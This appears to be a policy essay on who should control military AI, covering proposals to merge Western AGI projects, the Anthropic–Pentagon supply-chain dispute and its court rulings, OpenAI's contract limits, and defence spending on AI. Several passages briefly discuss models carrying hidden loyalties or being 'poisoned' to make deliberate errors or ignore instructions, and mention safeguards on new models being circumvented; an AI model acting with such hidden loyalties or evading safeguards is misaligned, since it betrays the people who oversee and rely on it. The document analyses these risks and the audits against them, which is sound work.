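Some plans for governing AI would merge the West's leading developers into one project, probably under close government control. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compared this with keeping several projects. A single project would end much of the racing between Western companies, although they think regulation could too. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining the West's computing power might extend its lead and leave more time for safety, or it might prompt China to combine its own projects. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard but would attract more determined thieves.

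Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any company has today, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the models available to the public would fall further behind. It would probably have closer ties with the government, because "there's only one President" and his attention would no longer be divided among several companies.

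These conditions would make exclusive access much easier to keep and hidden loyalties harder to detect. Safeguards might help, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or banning the project from political lobbying. But competing companies have to offer good models or lose customers, while a single project would do so only because of a rule that a powerful leader might change. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", though they stress that they are very uncertain.

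In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed sharing control with allies. His "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would bring together the United States, other democracies and the leading AI and chip companies. He expected the computing needed for the largest models to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than almost any company could afford. His closest precedent was the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin was the main contractor and allies joined in three tiers based on their contributions. He admitted that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

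The partnership would start by buying a new generation of chips and training one frontier model, with thorough testing throughout. If this went well, it would build larger clusters and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Finally, it would seek agreements with adversaries and let them monitor some of its work.

Belfield compared the partnership with private projects and a purely American project. He ranked the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He thought the American project would be more secure, but ranked it last for preventing misuse. He thought private projects were the most feasible because they already exist. These rankings are his own judgements, but he gives a plausible reason for them. A leader would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to take part. By contrast,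 the US government kept some of the Manhattan Project's funding secret from the cabinet, the vice-president and Congress.

The partnership's weakness is how much control the United States would have. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and the data centres to be on American soil. Allies could complain or leave, and at first this would be a serious threat, because the project would need chip-making machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. But once the project had trained a very powerful model, the United States could keep using it without the allies. They would therefore have least influence after the partnership had absorbed its rivals, when misuse would be most dangerous.

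Formal voting rights might help. In a later podcast, Forethought discussed voting rules that might make an American-led coalition workable, and an "Intelsat model", named after an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Belfield thinks the United States is unlikely to join a project in which others could outvote it.

Either kind of merger would also remove the choice of suppliers that the Pentagon says it wants. People who defend democratic authority over AI therefore have no particular reason to support a merger, and those who fear a coup have strong reasons to be wary of one.

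### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company disabling or secretly controlling military systems | Officials can take a task that one model refuses to another |
| Legislation | Abuses that are legal today | Breaches are hard to detect in secret work |
| Courts | Unlawful orders and retaliation | Cases are slow, and victims must know they have been harmed |
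| Models that refuse illegal orders | Abuses that depend on AI labour | The customer may demand a version that does not refuse |

Michael wants several suppliers on identical terms because, he said, "I need redundancy". Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, but to make a coup harder. These aims can conflict. Suppose three independently built models each have a 50 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order. If the order requires all three models, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of succeeding (0.5³). If it requires only one, and the official can try each in turn, the chance is 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³).

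The Pentagon's redundancy is closer to the second case, because it is meant to let the military keep working when one model is unavailable. It protects the military from a bad supplier but also makes it easier to ignore a good supplier's refusal. To guard against a coup, the government would have to divide the work so that no single person or model controlled enough force to carry one out.

Michael's argument gives him little reason to object to legislation, because a limit set by Congress would not be undemocratic in his sense. Abiri starts from the opposite side and reaches the same remedy. He credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but thinks that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". A law would also bind every supplier, so a careful company would not lose work to a less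 careful one. It would not stop a leader who had already decided to break the law, but soldiers and engineers would have a clearer idea of which orders they should refuse.

Courts can act against a government even when it has a majority in the legislature. In a brief filed by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argued that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review. But according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology industry association CCIA, Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling on its designation, and a second court then reached the opposite result after giving the Pentagon "more deference" on national security. Anthropic also knew what the government had done to it, whereas people tracked by a classified system may never find out and so may never sue.

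Training models to refuse illegal orders could replace some of the protection that human soldiers and officials now provide. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. However, Abiri notes that the constitution does not fully cover some specialised models, and that Anthropic said its military models would not necessarily be trained on it. The models most likely to be used in a coup may therefore lack this protection.

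Refusals also carry risks. A model that mistakes a lawful order for an illegal one could get soldiers killed, as in Michael's example of the drone attack. Someone also has to decide what the model should refuse. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and the result overlapped with the company's own principles by only about 50 per cent. This suggests that it matters who writes the principles, though it does not show that the public and the company disagreed about coups. A model that visibly refuses orders could also still have a hidden loyalty, so Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine training data and code as well as the finished model.

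### Where the two positions agree

The two sides disagree less than the language of vetoes and coups suggests. Michael said "We want guardrails", provided they suit military work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful uses of AI for national security apart from its two limits. AFPI's Thayer agreed with the judge who ruled for Anthropic that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security.

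Both sides fear secret tampering. Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it deliberately made errors or ignored instructions, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues mean by a hidden loyalty. Independent audits, and records that the supplier cannot alter, would help with both. Someone outside the chain of command would have to see the records to protect against officials as well.

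The two sides could also agree that models should refuse plainly illegal orders. A contract for "all lawful uses" does not cover unlawful ones, so a model that refused to fire on peaceful protesters would be consistent with it. American soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and applying the same standard to models would leave doubtful cases to officers and courts. Davidson and colleagues also recommend writing rules against coups into government contracts.

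Agreeing on what to do is harder when the law is silent or officials interpret it in secret. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael said, "You have to trust your military to do the right thing." Americans have good reason for some of that trust, because their armed forces have long obeyed elected governments. But those forces were made up of people who could refuse orders, so their record is weaker evidence of how a military would behave if AI did much of their work.

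## Whether a supplier can limit what a military does

The argument over who should control military AI matters less if suppliers' limits never change what a military does. Four large American companies have tried to set such limits since 2018. Google left a military project, Microsoft cut off services to a foreign intelligence unit, Anthropic refused to give up two contract terms, and OpenAI negotiated its own limits with the customer that had just rejected Anthropic's.

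### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the image recognition. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Days later, chief executive Sundar Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles still allowed military work on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

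The Pentagon had about nine months to find other suppliers. Palantir took over much of the work, and Maven grew from a tool for labelling images into today's targeting platform. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. There is no public sign that Google's departure delayed the project or narrowed its purpose.

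Leaving may have had an indirect effect. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, including a requirement that operators be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The protest at Google had drawn attention to military AI, and officials needed engineers who were willing to work with them. But the protesters wanted some uses of AI to be off limits, and the principles do not rule out any use.

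Google's limits lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it removed the passages on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security. Its competitors had already loosened theirs. In 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January, Anthropic began granting selected government agencies exceptions to its usage policy in June, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November.

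All of this happened before Hegseth threatened any developer, so coercion cannot explain it. Competition for customers and a sincere belief that democracies need AI probably each explain part of it. A company can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes, so the policy is a weak promise to the public unless something else holds the company to it.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken those terms. After the news reports, it ordered a second review, which found evidence supporting parts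 of them. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Here a supplier did stop a customer from using its product in a forbidden way. Microsoft could do so because it ran the servers, but it had not found the breach itself. Smith said the company respected its customers' privacy and had looked only at its own business records. It might therefore never have acted without the journalists and their sources. The customer was also foreign, so although Israel could take its business elsewhere, it could not shut Microsoft out of the American market.

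The people whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded may have gained very little. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other work for the Israeli military.

Customers can write contracts to prevent this kind of cut-off. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's large cloud agreement with Google and Amazon bars both companies from suspending its access, even if Israel breaks their usual terms. President Trump's June 2026 rule against suppliers disabling military systems has a similar aim. Such rules protect soldiers from losing a tool in battle, but they also prevent suppliers from cutting off access as Microsoft did.

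### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon used Claude for many months under a policy that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk during that time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a high-level clearance, and outside the talks about the limits, the company heard only praise from its government customers.

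Anthropic gave a practical reason for each limit. It told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

At the meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or compromised. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or face either a supply chain risk designation or use of the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

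At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Civilian agencies obeyed the order, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the housing finance regulator. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them.

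The Pentagon gave its written reasons later, in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael dated 2 March. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute this in court. It instead raised the concern that a future model might arrive with hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in that respect than any other company's "black box" model.

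Michael's emails also weaken his case. On 4 March, two days after he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The court saw a further contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The two views are not strictly incompatible, since a government can depend on a supplier it does not trust. But a government with that worry would inspect the product or look for another supplier, and the Pentagon's records do not show which milder measures it considered.

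### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two laws grant separate powers. The table shows how the cases differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against attacks through the technology supply chain | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
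| Threat it describes | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
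| Chance to respond | Too little before the penalty | Prompt notice and a fair chance |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the 2010 law. Much of her evidence came from officials' own statements, including Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance" and a memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". She also pointed out that the law does not let the defence secretary exclude a company from other agencies or order contractors to stop all business with it.

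At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot properly evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). This is a real problem, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon was buying from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed only in that the government had lost trust in it, and Lin found that this was mainly because of the company's criticism.

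The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

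Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling, which Rao joined. The case depended on whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a supply chain risk, and Katsas held that it need not. He read "manipulate" as a word that can mean to arrange or control something skilfully, and "deny" as one that can mean to decline to allow something. In a passage that CCIA quotes, he wrote that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc reported. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation then under way.

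Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. Based on its wording and history, she read it as a defence against "nefarious actors" who deliberately subvert products by deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as the Pentagon found that restriction unreasonable.

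Suppose a company sells the army mapping software for use abroad, with a lock that stops it from working inside the United States. The lock controls how the software operates and blocks some uses. If the army signed the contract and later decided that the lock was unreasonable, the company could count as a security risk without having hidden or broken anything. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, expects this to make technology firms warier of defence work.

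The majority's position has some merit. A commander whose software won't carry out an order has the same problem whether the supplier is an enemy agent or objects to war on principle, and judges are badly placed to decide which tools an army needs. That is a good reason to let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, which Lin agreed it was free to do, and Anthropic did not ask to keep the work against the Pentagon's wishes. It is a weaker reason to apply a label that also stops contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work and presents the company to other customers as dangerous.

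The two rulings on the supply chain laws can both be correct, because the laws are worded differently. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging what the same officials did over the same few days. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the court's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

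Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described a different threat. The court had not ruled on the rehearing request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The prediction is plausible but far from certain, because three cases do not show how often the court rejects such requests.

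The Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their own names. The America First Policy Institute, where Thayer works, says it filed the only brief supporting the government. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors' non-defence dealings with the company, but the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude from returning to military systems.

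Neither court said that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's limits. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only a company's right to refuse without punishment. The military could still buy a model from another supplier and use it in the way Anthropic had tried to prevent.

### Do OpenAI's limits bind?

OpenAI says its 27 February agreement for classified networks forbids much the same uses as Anthropic's two limits. Critics doubted that the contract clearly forbade those uses, and within three days the two sides had added the clause against deliberate tracking. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal. He also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the models unless the parties changed the contract again.

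Suppose a Pentagon analyst buys phone location data and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest in Phoenix. The purchase may be legal, so a contract for "all lawful purposes" might allow the request, but the new clause forbids it. Now suppose the analyst is looking for spies and asks for every phone that has been near a foreign consulate in Houston, and the list includes 4,000 Americans who went there for visas. The analyst did not set out to track those people, so a ban on deliberate tracking may not cover this. Anthropic warned of a very similar problem, that Claude could collect more than a user intended.

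The limit on autonomous weapons is weaker because it depends on the Pentagon's own rules. Keeping the models in the cloud may be a stronger limit, but a cloud model could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected.

In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them was false. His company had just lost the contract to OpenAI, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. His criticism of the wording has held up better than his criticism of the safeguards, because outsiders can read the clauses OpenAI has published but cannot see whether its classifiers block anything.

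Altman told OpenAI's staff that they might approve of one military operation and object to another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript that CNBC saw and Techdirt quoted. This need not contradict the contract, which forbids categories of use rather than single operations. But someone has to decide whether a particular operation falls into a forbidden category. If the Pentagon alone decides, the limit depends on its good faith, whereas using OpenAI's classifiers to decide would give the company the say over individual operations that Altman ruled out.

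The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this problem worse. A classifier that blocks a request stops the software from working, which a purely contractual limit does not do. If Henderson has described the majority's reading correctly, OpenAI's best safeguard is also the one most likely to make the company a supply chain risk, should the Pentagon find that safeguard unreasonable. The ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to prefer promises that they cannot enforce.

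OpenAI seems to have won the tracking clause despite Hegseth's order to accept no limits beyond the law. In the same week, Michael thought he was close to a deal with Anthropic. Both suggest that the Pentagon objected less to limits themselves than to a company defending them in public, and Lin read the evidence the same way. Suppliers may therefore get better terms by negotiating quietly.

The timing also fits the opposite explanation. OpenAI asked for the clause after a weekend of public anger, which Anthropic's refusal had helped to cause. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier and had good reason not to lose another. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's defiance won a concession for its competitor, and quiet negotiation alone would have failed.

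### How much leverage did Anthropic have?

In February 2026 Claude looked very hard to replace. Hegseth called it a danger but insisted that Anthropic keep supplying it for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which set a deadline of 2 September. DefenseScoop later reported that the Pentagon expected to move the last of its classified AI work by October, about seven months after the designation. The delay does not show exactly how hard the switch was, because Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March, and in April the administration was reportedly still letting staff and contractors use Claude,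 according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

The longer a supplier would take to replace, the stronger its threat to leave. Seven months without a replacement is a long time in a war, though it is short compared with a permanent limit. Suppose the limit would do the military 20 units of harm over the life of the contract, and each month without a good model would do 10. If replacement takes seven months, losing the supplier does 70 units of harm, and the official should accept the limit once the chance of the supplier leaving passes 20/70, or about 29 per cent. If replacement takes one month, losing the supplier does only 10 units of harm, and the official should reject the limit even if the supplier is certain to leave.

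The agreements of 1 May moved the Pentagon towards the second case. It has approved eight companies for classified networks, so it should be able to replace any one of them much faster than it replaced Claude. Anthropic had already weakened its own position by promising to help with the handover.

The government could also hurt Anthropic far more than Anthropic could hurt the government. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the designation and related orders, if they took full effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value. Most companies would find it very hard to refuse the government if they risked losing that much, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

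Anthropic regained some leverage in April by building a model that nobody else had. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. The company briefed senior officials before the release and held talks at the White House on 17 April about ways to work together. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to use the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers argued that Anthropic was a threat.

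Officials' interest in Mythos did not get Anthropic its two limits back, and the Pentagon continued to defend the designation in court. The government also had other ways to apply pressure. According to Techdirt, the Trump administration placed export controls on Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, in June after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Having a unique model can make the government want to talk to a supplier, but it also gives the government more reasons to control that supplier.

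### Which kinds of influence worked

Contract terms had a modest effect. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's limits until early 2026 and accepted OpenAI's clause on tracking, so it sometimes agrees to more than the law requires. It has also shown that it will punish a company for keeping terms the Pentagon once accepted. Nobody outside the government knows whether it obeyed either company's limits. The full text of OpenAI's contract and the draft that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March would help to settle how much OpenAI won. If that draft kept both of Anthropic's limits, bargaining had come much closer to success than the outcome suggests.

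Technical control worked once, when Microsoft switched off its services, but this depended on journalists exposing the breach and on the customer being unable to retaliate. OpenAI has more control over its military models than Anthropic had over Claude, but it has not published a case in which it blocked a forbidden use. Records of blocked requests, checked by a congressional committee or an inspector general, would be good evidence that its safeguards work. The evidence would be even better if the Pentagon tolerated such blocks for a year without threatening the company.

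Expert advice has no documented success in any of the four cases. When Anthropic warned that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, Hegseth called the warning understandable but still demanded unrestricted use. However, advice may work without the public learning of it, because an official who cancels a bad project has no reason to announce it. In June, Trump ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons. If the update sets strict reliability standards, and the drafting papers show that developers' warnings led to them, suppliers had more influence than their public defeats suggest.

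Being hard to replace gained Anthropic several months, but no lasting concession. The work also continued in the two cases where a company left. Palantir continued Maven after Google's exit, and the Pentagon gave Claude's work to Anthropic's competitors. The threat to leave would look stronger if those replacements turned out to be much worse, or if the Pentagon came back to Anthropic and accepted its limits. If the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and overturned the designation, the next supplier to refuse would risk losing a contract, but probably not the rest of its business.

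## Whether defence demand speeds up AI development

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled in the six months after the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the company's securities filings that imply revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth had slowed by the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but revenue was still 47 per cent higher than in the second. This is an imperfect test of whether developers need defence customers, because a court order protected much of Anthropic's civilian business and sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. Still, a company that depended on military money would have struggled to grow this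 fast.

### Contract sums and computing bills

The table compares the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI with the $200 million ceiling of each July 2025 prototype agreement and the Pentagon's typical first commitment of about $2 million. Anthropic's computing cost comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The OpenAI figures are older and come from Sam Altman, who said in November 2025 that the company expected annualised revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of that year and had about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over eight years.

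| Compared with | Amount | $200 million ceiling | $2 million first commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Anthropic's computing cost, second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
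| OpenAI's computing commitments, November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

These percentages overstate the relative size of the contracts, because the contract ceiling covers two years and some of the figures it is compared with cover only three months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $200 million in about 26 hours.

The agreements mattered more when the companies signed them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so $100 million a year from the Pentagon would have been 1.8 per cent of its annualised revenue. A year later it would have been 0.15 per cent, because commercial sales had grown twelvefold while the agreement's ceiling had stayed the same.

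AI developers also earn government revenue outside prototype agreements. In court declarations from March 2026, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's head of public sector tied more than $150 million of annual recurring revenue to existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He expected more than $500 million from the whole public sector in 2026, and several billion within five years. He had a reason to give high figures, since Anthropic was trying to show how much the government had harmed it. Even so, $500 million is 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

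Defence ties can also cost a developer money. Anthropic says it gave up revenue by cutting off Chinese-linked firms, and the amount it reports is probably more than it could have earned under its prototype agreement.

### The Pentagon's AI budget

Defence contracts could become much larger. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. One per cent of the $1.1 trillion defence bill now before the Senate would be $11 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That money would have to pay for much besides frontier models, such as software that recognises objects in drone footage.

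The Pentagon has asked for far more money for autonomy. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", about 7 per cent of a total request of $1.45 trillion. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 242 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before. Most of this money is unlikely to reach frontier developers because, according to DefenseScoop (2026), it is meant for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", meaning supply lines under attack. If frontier developers won 1 per cent of the group's budget, for example by supplying software that coordinates drones, they would share $546 million.

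Congress may not provide most of the $54.6 billion. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a package of this size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion, about a fifth, into regular funds. Its priorities include munitions, missile defence and drones.

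### How much time the money could buy

A rough calculation turns these sums into time. Suppose that a developer doubles its spending on computing power every year, and that military revenue increases that spending by a fraction *x*. The developer then reaches any given level of spending earlier by:

365 × log₂(1 + *x*) days

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on computing power at an annual rate of $22.4 billion. The table shows how much time a developer of that size would save by spending each sum entirely on computing power.

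| Extra money a year | What it represents | Share of computing bill | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The prototype ceiling, spread over two years | 0.4% | 2 days |
| $500 million | Anthropic's expected public sector revenue for 2026 | 2.2% | 12 days |
| $2.75 billion | A quarter of all Pentagon spending on AI | 12% | 2 months |
| $11 billion | All Pentagon spending on AI | 49% | 7 months |

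These are upper limits, because some of the revenue would pay for running models for the military, and a developer whose spending more than doubles each year would gain less time. The calculation also assumes that a lack of money limits the developer. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, so it could have spent another $100 million on training without Pentagon money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total it had raised from investors at $141 billion, about 176 times the combined ceiling of all four prototype agreements.

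Defence work could slow training slightly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. When chips are this scarce, a developer may have to choose between using them to serve defence customers and using them to train its next model.

### Studies of government demand

The best evidence that government customers can speed up AI development comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition firms that won police contracts. These contracts often gave firms access to surveillance video, but some police forces could collect far more of it than others. The economists compared what firms produced before and after winning a contract, and found that firms with data-rich contracts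 went on to develop substantially more software for commercial customers than firms with data-poor ones.

Both groups of firms had won police contracts, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the data from the effects of money and prestige. The explanation is also plausible, because a firm that trains an algorithm to find a suspect in a crowd can use much of the same work to recognise a customer at a bank.

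*AI-tocracy* (2023), a second study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, with Andrew Kao, examined why police bought facial recognition. It matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. The purchases also seem to have reduced protest, because weather that usually encouraged protests had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of the technology.

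Firms produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a facial recognition contract than before it. They also became more likely to export, and firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. Some of the 49 per cent increase might have happened anyway, and the number of products is weak evidence of how advanced they are. Even so, the two studies together are good evidence that a state can help an AI industry by buying from it.

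Chinese firms' contracts with the police are weaker evidence about frontier models. The police had millions of hours of video that private firms could not easily obtain, and the firms could reuse what they learned from it. Frontier developers mostly need text, code and computing power. Google has promised never to train its public models on the Pentagon's data, and secrecy rules would stop other developers from freely reusing classified material.

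Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen examined defence research more broadly in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may fund research in industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, the economists used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and foreign threats than on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to 4.3 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

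This result counts against the view that military money merely replaces private money, but the percentage does not carry over directly to frontier AI. Suppose an industry spends $20 billion of government money and $80 billion of private money on research. A 10% increase in government money, or $2 billion, would bring in $3.4 billion of private money, which is $1.72 for each public dollar. If the government's share were only $1 billion out of $100 billion, a 10% increase would be $100 million, and it would have to bring in $4.3 billion, or $43 for each public dollar. That is hardly believable, and frontier AI is much closer to the second case.

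Moretti and colleagues also found that government-funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad. If this is true of AI, American military funding could speed up foreign developers too, and would widen the American lead by less than supporters of the funding hope.

Companies competing for contracts can spend their own money on research before they win anything. In 1988 the economist Frank Lichtenberg estimated that an extra dollar of competitively awarded federal contracts led American firms to spend 54 cents more on research. At that rate, the full $800 million available under the four prototype agreements would lead to $432 million of private research, less than Anthropic earns in three days.

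### Integrated circuits and the Minuteman missile

Some technology executives see the Cold War as a model for their industry's return to defence work. Chen and colleagues quoted Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as saying there was "a long history here that we are kind of hoping to return to". Integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip, are the best-known part of that history.

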